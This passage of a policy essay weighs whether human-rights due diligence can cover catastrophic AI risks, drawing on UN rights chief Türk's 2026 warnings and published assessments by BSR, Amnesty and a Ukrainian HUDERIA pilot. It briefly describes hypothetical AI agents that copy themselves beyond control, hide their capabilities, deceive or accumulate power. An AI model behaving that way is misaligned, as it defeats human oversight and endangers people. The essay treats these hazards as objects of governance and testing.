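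The order of the speech also suggests that Türk had not yet fully connected the two subjects. After asking for red lines and verification, he said that "we also need to consider" AI's human rights impacts on employment, democracy and the environment. The "also" makes human extinction sound separate from human rights impacts. But he had introduced the whole passage as about unfamiliar threats to "our rights", so this may just be loose phrasing.

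Reuters' *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026) reported that the UN rights chief would urge companies in the coming days to reduce the risks. His warning placed no new obligation on governments, since even the Human Rights Council's resolutions are recommendations.

### The letter of 14 September

A week later Türk sent states and AI developers an open letter that linked catastrophe and human rights much more closely. According to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), he wrote that the race to build more powerful AI was increasing "existential risks to every aspect of our lives". He said the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security were under threat, and he wanted AI's risks judged primarily by their effect on human rights. In his view, AI safety includes actively protecting people, communities,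 institutions and future generations, as well as ensuring humanity's survival.

Almost any description of examples B and C should include the rights to life, health and security. The right to food is less obvious, and it shows how starting from rights can help an assessor. A developer who asked how an escaped agent could affect this right might think of ports, refrigerated warehouses and payment systems. If the agent disabled a country's card payments for two weeks, people without cash could go hungry even while shops had food. A team that thought only about explosions and pandemics might miss this.

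Türk is also more specific about who must act. He said the few states that host leading AI companies have "a particular obligation" to make those companies behave responsibly and to hold them to account if they do not. He described companies in China and the United States as at the forefront and asked the two countries to align their rules. He said host states should make companies report serious incidents and carry out human rights due diligence, and should verify what AI systems can do. In the speech he had also addressed countries in AI's supply chains, which would include the Netherlands, where a company makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips.

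Supply chains matter as a source of leverage because a letter is not binding. *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), asks what leverage governments would have if major AI companies declined to take part. A country that supplies chips or chipmaking machines could attach conditions to their sale, even if a developer's own government did nothing. In November 2025, Türk also supported negotiations on a legally binding agreement and pointed to courts in several countries that had held companies accountable for human rights abuses, as Global Issues reported in *AI misuse and corporate influence present ‘clear and present’ challenge* (2025).

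AFP's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) quotes Türk's warning of "irreversible change" that would affect generations to come. He also wrote that young people now entering adulthood will inherit the results of decisions they have no say in. An assessor would need separate entries for these young people and for people not yet born.

### The industry's answer came first

The best-known industry statement at the time was an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published two days before Türk sent the letter. It called for companies to slow down so that safeguards could catch up, and its proposals included outside evaluation of models and cooperation between governments. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei. Türk welcomed the essay but called self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" and wanted governments to require the measures that Amodei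 was asking companies to support.

Türk's speech complicates the accusation that talk of existential risk serves the industry. He took the warning from industry insiders, as AlgorithmWatch might have feared, but he also complained that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI, and that the freedom they talked about was little more than freedom to exploit people's data. He treated the danger as a reason to take decisions away from the companies. Governments may not do so, and the companies could still gain if regulators relied on them for the tests.

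Türk continued to voice concern about corporate power after the September warnings. In November, according to Euronews' *UN-Menschenrechtschef Türk* (2026), he described AI as ruled in a medieval way by a few technology companies. He had made a similar point in February, when he told Sharma that some companies had bigger budgets than small countries. The existential warning was new in 2026 and added to his older complaint about who controls AI.

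### A new warning beside the old method

In September, Türk asked for human rights due diligence, which the Guiding Principles have recommended since 2011, as well as incident reports and verification of AI's abilities. He gave no procedure for combining them, and his office offered no new way to assess catastrophic hazards. An assessor working on example B would still have to decide how to enter a test of weapons uplift as a risk to the right to life, how to record that risk's probability, and how to rank it against staff reading 180,000 innocent conversations each year.

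The June report improved the method by recommending assessments that begin with design and development. Unlike Article 27, a rule requiring this would have covered OpenAI's unreleased prototype.

Not every company can do such an assessment. Participants at a Geneva event that the Global Network Initiative wrote up observed that start-ups often rely on large technology companies for their models, data and computing power, and have few resources for due diligence. A start-up that builds a study aid on the model in example B can check whether its product treats pupils fairly, but it cannot realistically hire biologists to test whether the model would help someone make biological weapons. If governments make due diligence mandatory, they should require the model's developer to test for catastrophic risks and tell its customers what it found.

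### Where red lines come from

In 2026, human rights language arguably proved able to describe catastrophic AI risks. Türk relied on an existing right, the right to life, which the Human Rights Committee had already applied to weapons of mass destruction. He could therefore say which governments owed a duty and why a company could not decide the matter alone. IHRB likewise describes AI's risks to individuals, institutions and societies as systemic, cross-border and potentially irreversible.

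A sceptic would answer that the useful parts of Türk's proposal come from safety regulation and that the rights language was added afterwards. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists at leading AI companies, called for AI red lines by the end of 2026 (The Star, *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN*, 2025). Türk made the same request a year later.

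A group of UN experts on business and human rights had called for red lines a few months before the scientists did. Their report on how states and companies buy and use AI was issued in May (United Nations, 2025), and according to ReliefWeb, they wanted "clear red lines" against remote real-time facial recognition, mass surveillance and predictive policing. The scientists' campaign in turn borrowed from rights advocates. According to CoinGeek, its suggested prohibitions include social scoring and mass surveillance, as well as the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could attack critical infrastructure.

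The other demands have two ancestries as well.

| Demand in September 2026 | Earlier version in rights practice | Earlier version in safety practice |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines | Bans on uses such as predictive policing | Limits on what an AI system may be able to do |
| Independent verification | Outside audits for discrimination, errors and privacy violations | Outside tests of a model's dangerous abilities |
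| Reports of serious incidents | Complaints by the people harmed | Accident reporting in aviation and nuclear power |
| Human rights due diligence | The UN Guiding Principles | Developers' own risk assessments, which need not involve the people affected |

The two columns differ mainly in what somebody has to check. An inspector can enforce a ban on predictive policing by finding out what software the police use and what they do with it. An auditor can check the welfare office's system by comparing its decisions for different groups. But example C bans agents that can copy themselves to outside computers, so an inspector has no use or decision to examine. Somebody has to test whether the agent can copy itself and make sure that it is not hiding what it can do. Rights practice has no experience of such testing, so the sceptic is right about where the technical work comes from.

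The sceptic is less convincing about the rest. A safety test can show that the agent copies itself in ten minutes, but it cannot determine who must be told, whether the public may see the result, or whether a company may go ahead because the expected benefits are large. On the last point, Türk said that nobody should have to surrender their rights "in exchange for claims of technological progress". This resembles the UN guide's rule against offsetting one right with another, and it would rule out a common defence of risky AI development, that faster cures will save more lives than an accident would take. A developer could reply that patients who die waiting for a cure also had a right to life, and Türk's statement does not resolve that conflict.

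## What completed assessments of general-purpose AI have recorded

Türk wants companies to assess how AI affects human rights, and a few organisations have already published assessments of generative AI. Completed assessments are better evidence than blank forms when judging whether the method can describe catastrophic hazards. *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025), by the consultancy BSR, covers the whole industry. Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell* (2026) focuses on the data that companies use to build their models. *From Treaty to Practice*, by Leslie and Klymchuk, describes how six Ukrainian products were assessed using HUDERIA.

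| | BSR | Amnesty International | Leslie and Klymchuk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Generative AI, from data suppliers to users | Data collection and processing for products such as ChatGPT and Gemini | Six products with specific uses |
| Sources of evidence | Interviews with industry, researchers and civil society; earlier unpublished assessments | Research, journalism and company documents | The companies' own assessments, with help from mentors |
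| Severity and likelihood | Severity in general terms; no likelihood ratings | Tests whether practices are compatible with human rights law | Companies asked for help in judging severity |
| Weapons uplift and loss of control | In the background chapter, with no right attached | The right to life is not among the four rights examined | The article does not reproduce the assessments |

### Weapons in the background chapter

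BSR is a non-profit consultancy and business network whose members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. It divides the industry into data suppliers, developers of the underlying models, developers who build products on those models, deployers, and individual users.

The consultancy BSR normally considers how likely a harm is in the near future, as well as its scope, scale and reversibility. It gave no likelihood ratings here because they would be less informative for a whole industry than for one product. That is reasonable, but readers then have no way to compare harms. For example, an image generator that mostly draws chief executives as white men gets the same kind of entry as a control panel that cuts off the electricity by mistake. BSR says that bad actors are certain to try to exploit generative AI. But in example B, about twenty groups try every year and nearly all fail, so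 knowing that attempts are certain is little help in estimating the risk.

BSR mentions both hazards in its background chapter. It lists dangerous capabilities that large models may develop, including deception, "weapons acquisition" and self-proliferation, and warns that a model might accumulate power and resources or carry out tasks without human control. It says these capabilities may harm human rights, but does not specify which rights. Neither hazard reappears in the later chapter that sorts risks by the right they affect, and the assessment never mentions biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

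In that later chapter, the right to life falls under a category called bodily integrity. The risks in this category are incitement to violence, help with violence or harassment against individuals, and failures of critical systems, which could include weapons going off unintentionally. Cyberattacks appear in another category, as a cause of lost or damaged property. The UN taxonomy of generative AI risks also puts them under property. BSR helped produce that taxonomy and built on it here, so the two lists are not independent evidence that rights specialists overlook weapons.

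### Filling in the table for example B

This omission would support the claim of misfit if the chapter on rights could not have covered weapons uplift. For every risk in that chapter, BSR gives an example of the harm, then describes what each of the five groups might have done, or failed to do, to make it possible.

One existing entry is close to example B. In it, criminals use AI to imitate the voice of a victim's relative and lure the victim somewhere to rob or assault them. The data supplier had left recordings of real people's voices in the training data, the model's developer had not trained the model to refuse such requests, and the product's developer had added no safeguards. An assessor could fill in the same layout for weapons uplift.

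| Group | Invented entry for weapons uplift |
|---|---|
| Data supplier | Leaves detailed laboratory methods for dangerous pathogens in the training data |
| Model developer | Tests for offensive language but not for help with weapons; lets anyone download the model |
| Product developer | Retrains the model as a laboratory assistant and weakens its refusals |
| Deployer | Has no staff who would recognise a dangerous conversation |
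| User | Divides a plan for an attack into questions that look innocent |

None of these entries requires a named victim or a decision about a particular person, so the method of rights assessment did not force BSR to leave weapons out. BSR also describes its list of risks as illustrative and accepts that generative AI could affect other rights. It more likely left weapons out because it chose risks from its experience of assessing companies' products. BSR says it consulted independent experts, including technical specialists, people who work on responsible AI, and digital rights organisations, but it does not mention specialists in weapons or disease.

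The completed table would still be of limited use to the developer in example B. It shows that a test is missing, but not how to run it or how much the model would help an attacker. A street robbery and a pandemic would also look much the same under "help with violence".

Example C fits the layout less well, because it has no malicious user and the developer runs the agent on its own computers. An assessor could enter the developer in several rows, since BSR recognises that one company can have several roles. But BSR's list of typical failures is mainly about what AI systems write. Under "scalable oversight", for example, it lists usage policies, the teams that enforce them, and filters for harmful content, none of which would stop an agent that can copy itself in ten minutes.

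### Responsibility and remedy

BSR argues that the developer of a general-purpose model often cannot prevent harm at the source, because harm depends on context. For example, the sentence "I will kill you" is unacceptable in a children's learning app but ordinary in a novel. Companies closer to the use may therefore be better placed to find and address the risks, although many lack the money and skills to do so.

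This reasoning works better for hate speech than for weapons. Detailed help with producing a contagious agent is dangerous in almost any product the public can use, so the model's developer is best placed to act. BSR does recommend that model developers consider releasing models in phases and screening the companies that want access.

Its approach to remedies also works differently for catastrophes. Under the UN principles, a company should help remedy a harm it caused or contributed to, but need not if it is only "directly linked" to the harm. BSR says a company with adequate safeguards is more likely to be only directly linked. The developer in example C would probably count as the cause, because its own actions were enough to produce the harm. In example B, the category would depend on how foreseeable the attack was and how good the safeguards were.

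If the attack killed 20,000 people and the developer had a filter that stopped three in four testers, the developer could argue that it had taken adequate care and owed the victims' families nothing. The rule gives companies a reason to take precautions, which is valuable when nobody can repair the harm. But it could leave the families dependent on the state. BSR accepts that companies cannot remedy society-wide harms alone and that courts and governments have to take part.

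### Amnesty on web scraping

Amnesty International's May 2026 briefing assesses popular generative AI tools against the rights to privacy, equality, freedom of expression and freedom of thought. Many companies train their models on data from web scraping, the automated copying of material from websites. Amnesty International concludes that systems built on unlawful scraping depend on mass invasions of privacy, and it calls for a ban on these systems.

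The people affected are as scattered as the possible victims in example B, since they include anyone whose personal information was on the websites that companies copied. No official made a decision about any of them individually, and the companies copied the data before they had a product to sell. Amnesty International could still describe an infringement, which is good evidence that a rights assessment can deal with scattered victims and with harm before deployment. But Amnesty International did not have to estimate the chance of the copying, because it had already happened. The developer in example B has to estimate the chance of an attack, which remains the harder problem.

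The briefing is about data and does not examine the right to life, so it is a poor test of how rights assessors handle weapons or loss of control. The ban could still affect both risks, because it would cover any chatbot built on unlawfully scraped data, possibly including the model in example B. Amnesty International regards small, specialised models as less prone to the problems of large ones, but a small model trained only on properly licensed virology papers might raise no privacy concerns and still give an attacker more help than a general chatbot.

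### Six products in Ukraine

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation led the HUDERIA pilot in 2024 and 2025 and gave each company a mentor with a legal focus. The products, none of which was a general-purpose model, were a video analysis platform, assistive technology for people managing autism or recovering from trauma, a career planner, a fitness app that uses a camera, a tool that fills in doctors' reports, and a platform for analysing publicly available intelligence.

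The participants asked for basic training in human rights and for guidance on complying with the EU's AI Act at the same time. According to Leslie and Klymchuk, they also wanted more concrete examples to help them judge how severe a risk was for different groups. Suppose the fitness app approves a badly performed squat. A healthy 25-year-old might have a sore back for a week, while a 70-year-old with brittle bones might break a vertebra. The company has to decide whether these are one harm or two, and how serious each is. It can ask a doctor who has treated both injuries, but a team rating the permanent loss of control over an AI system would have no past cases to consult.

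Assessing the video and intelligence platforms could have tested whether HUDERIA helps assessors notice threats to democracy, such as a government using surveillance to stay in power. But readers cannot check this, because Leslie and Klymchuk report what participants said about the process, not what they wrote in their assessments.

The companies were also using an unfinished method. Slides from July 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024) describe the pilots as part of the Council's continuing work on HUDERIA. Leslie helped design HUDERIA and Klymchuk advises a Ukrainian deputy minister, so their enthusiasm for the pilot needs support from people with less of a stake in it.

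### What developers have to measure

Developers who follow the EU's code of practice start with the hazards that BSR covered only in its background chapter, and have to measure what their models can do. The developer in example B might report that its model helps untrained testers complete three of the ten hardest steps in making a weapon, a result that interviews with digital rights organisations would not produce.

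BSR fairly criticizes many evaluations for measuring what a model can do and not how it affects people and society, and says that good results can give developers and their customers a false sense of security. A score of three steps out of ten, for example, does not show whose conversations the safeguards will interrupt or who would help the victims of an attack. BSR does not want companies to give up technical tests. It recommends that developers publish their evaluation methods, safeguards and identified risks with each model, and use both human rights assessments and other risk assessments when advising the companies that build on it.

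A developer who follows the code covers weapons because the code requires it, while Amnesty International covers scraping because it chose to study data. Differences between their documents therefore reflect their scope as much as their methods.

Published assessments may understate how much attention rights assessors pay to weapons, which would further distort the comparison. BSR notes that few human rights assessments of AI have been published in full, and it relied partly on unpublished ones. If any of those discussed weapons in detail, the company would have had good reason to keep that part secret.

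### A head-to-head test

A fairer comparison would have assessors use both methods on the same model, with the same information and time. The organisers could plant faults in the model and its safeguards, six that could lead to a catastrophe and six that would infringe rights in more ordinary ways. One catastrophic fault could be an agent on a closed network that can copy itself before anyone can cut off its access. An ordinary one could be a filter that flags speakers of one dialect too often. To test for weapons uplift safely, they could substitute instructions for making a harmless substance.

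The organisers would also have to separate the effect of each method from the effect of its users' training. Rights specialists normally carry out rights assessments and engineers normally carry out hazard analyses, so the organisers should randomly assign half of the participants from each profession to each method. The table gives invented results for the six catastrophic faults.

| Average number of faults found | Rights assessment | Hazard analysis |
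|---|---|---|
| Rights specialists | 1 | 3 |
| Safety engineers | 4 | 5 |

Across both methods, the engineers found 2.5 more faults on average than the rights specialists. Across both professions, people found only 1.5 more with hazard analysis than with rights assessment. Comparing only the usual pairings, in which rights specialists using rights assessment found one fault and engineers using hazard analysis found five, would wrongly credit hazard analysis with the whole difference. With results like these, adding an engineer to a rights team would help more than giving the team a different form. The pattern might reverse for the six ordinary faults, because rights specialists would know better what to look for.

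The organisers should also vary the instructions, telling only half the teams to look for catastrophes. If rights teams found the catastrophic faults only when told to look, their instructions would better explain gaps like the one in BSR's rights chapter. If they missed the faults either way, the case that rights assessment is poorly suited to catastrophic hazards would be much stronger. Another group could record causal pathways and rights in one document, to test whether this helps teams find more faults or only takes them longer.

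Reviewers who do not know which method a team used should then judge the safeguards it proposes. Telling engineers to be more vigilant, for instance, would not fix the self-copying agent.

Such a test would be affordable for a large developer or a government. If ten teams of three worked for two weeks on each combination of profession and method, the test would take 240 person-weeks, or about five years of one person's time. The variations would add to this. Ukraine could try a smaller version on ordinary products, since in August 2025 its ministry added HUDERIA to the country's AI sandbox, a programme for testing new systems.

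Even the full test could not show which method better estimates the probability of a rare disaster, because nobody knows the true probability. The organisers can also plant only faults they have thought of, so a team that did well might still miss an unforeseen danger.
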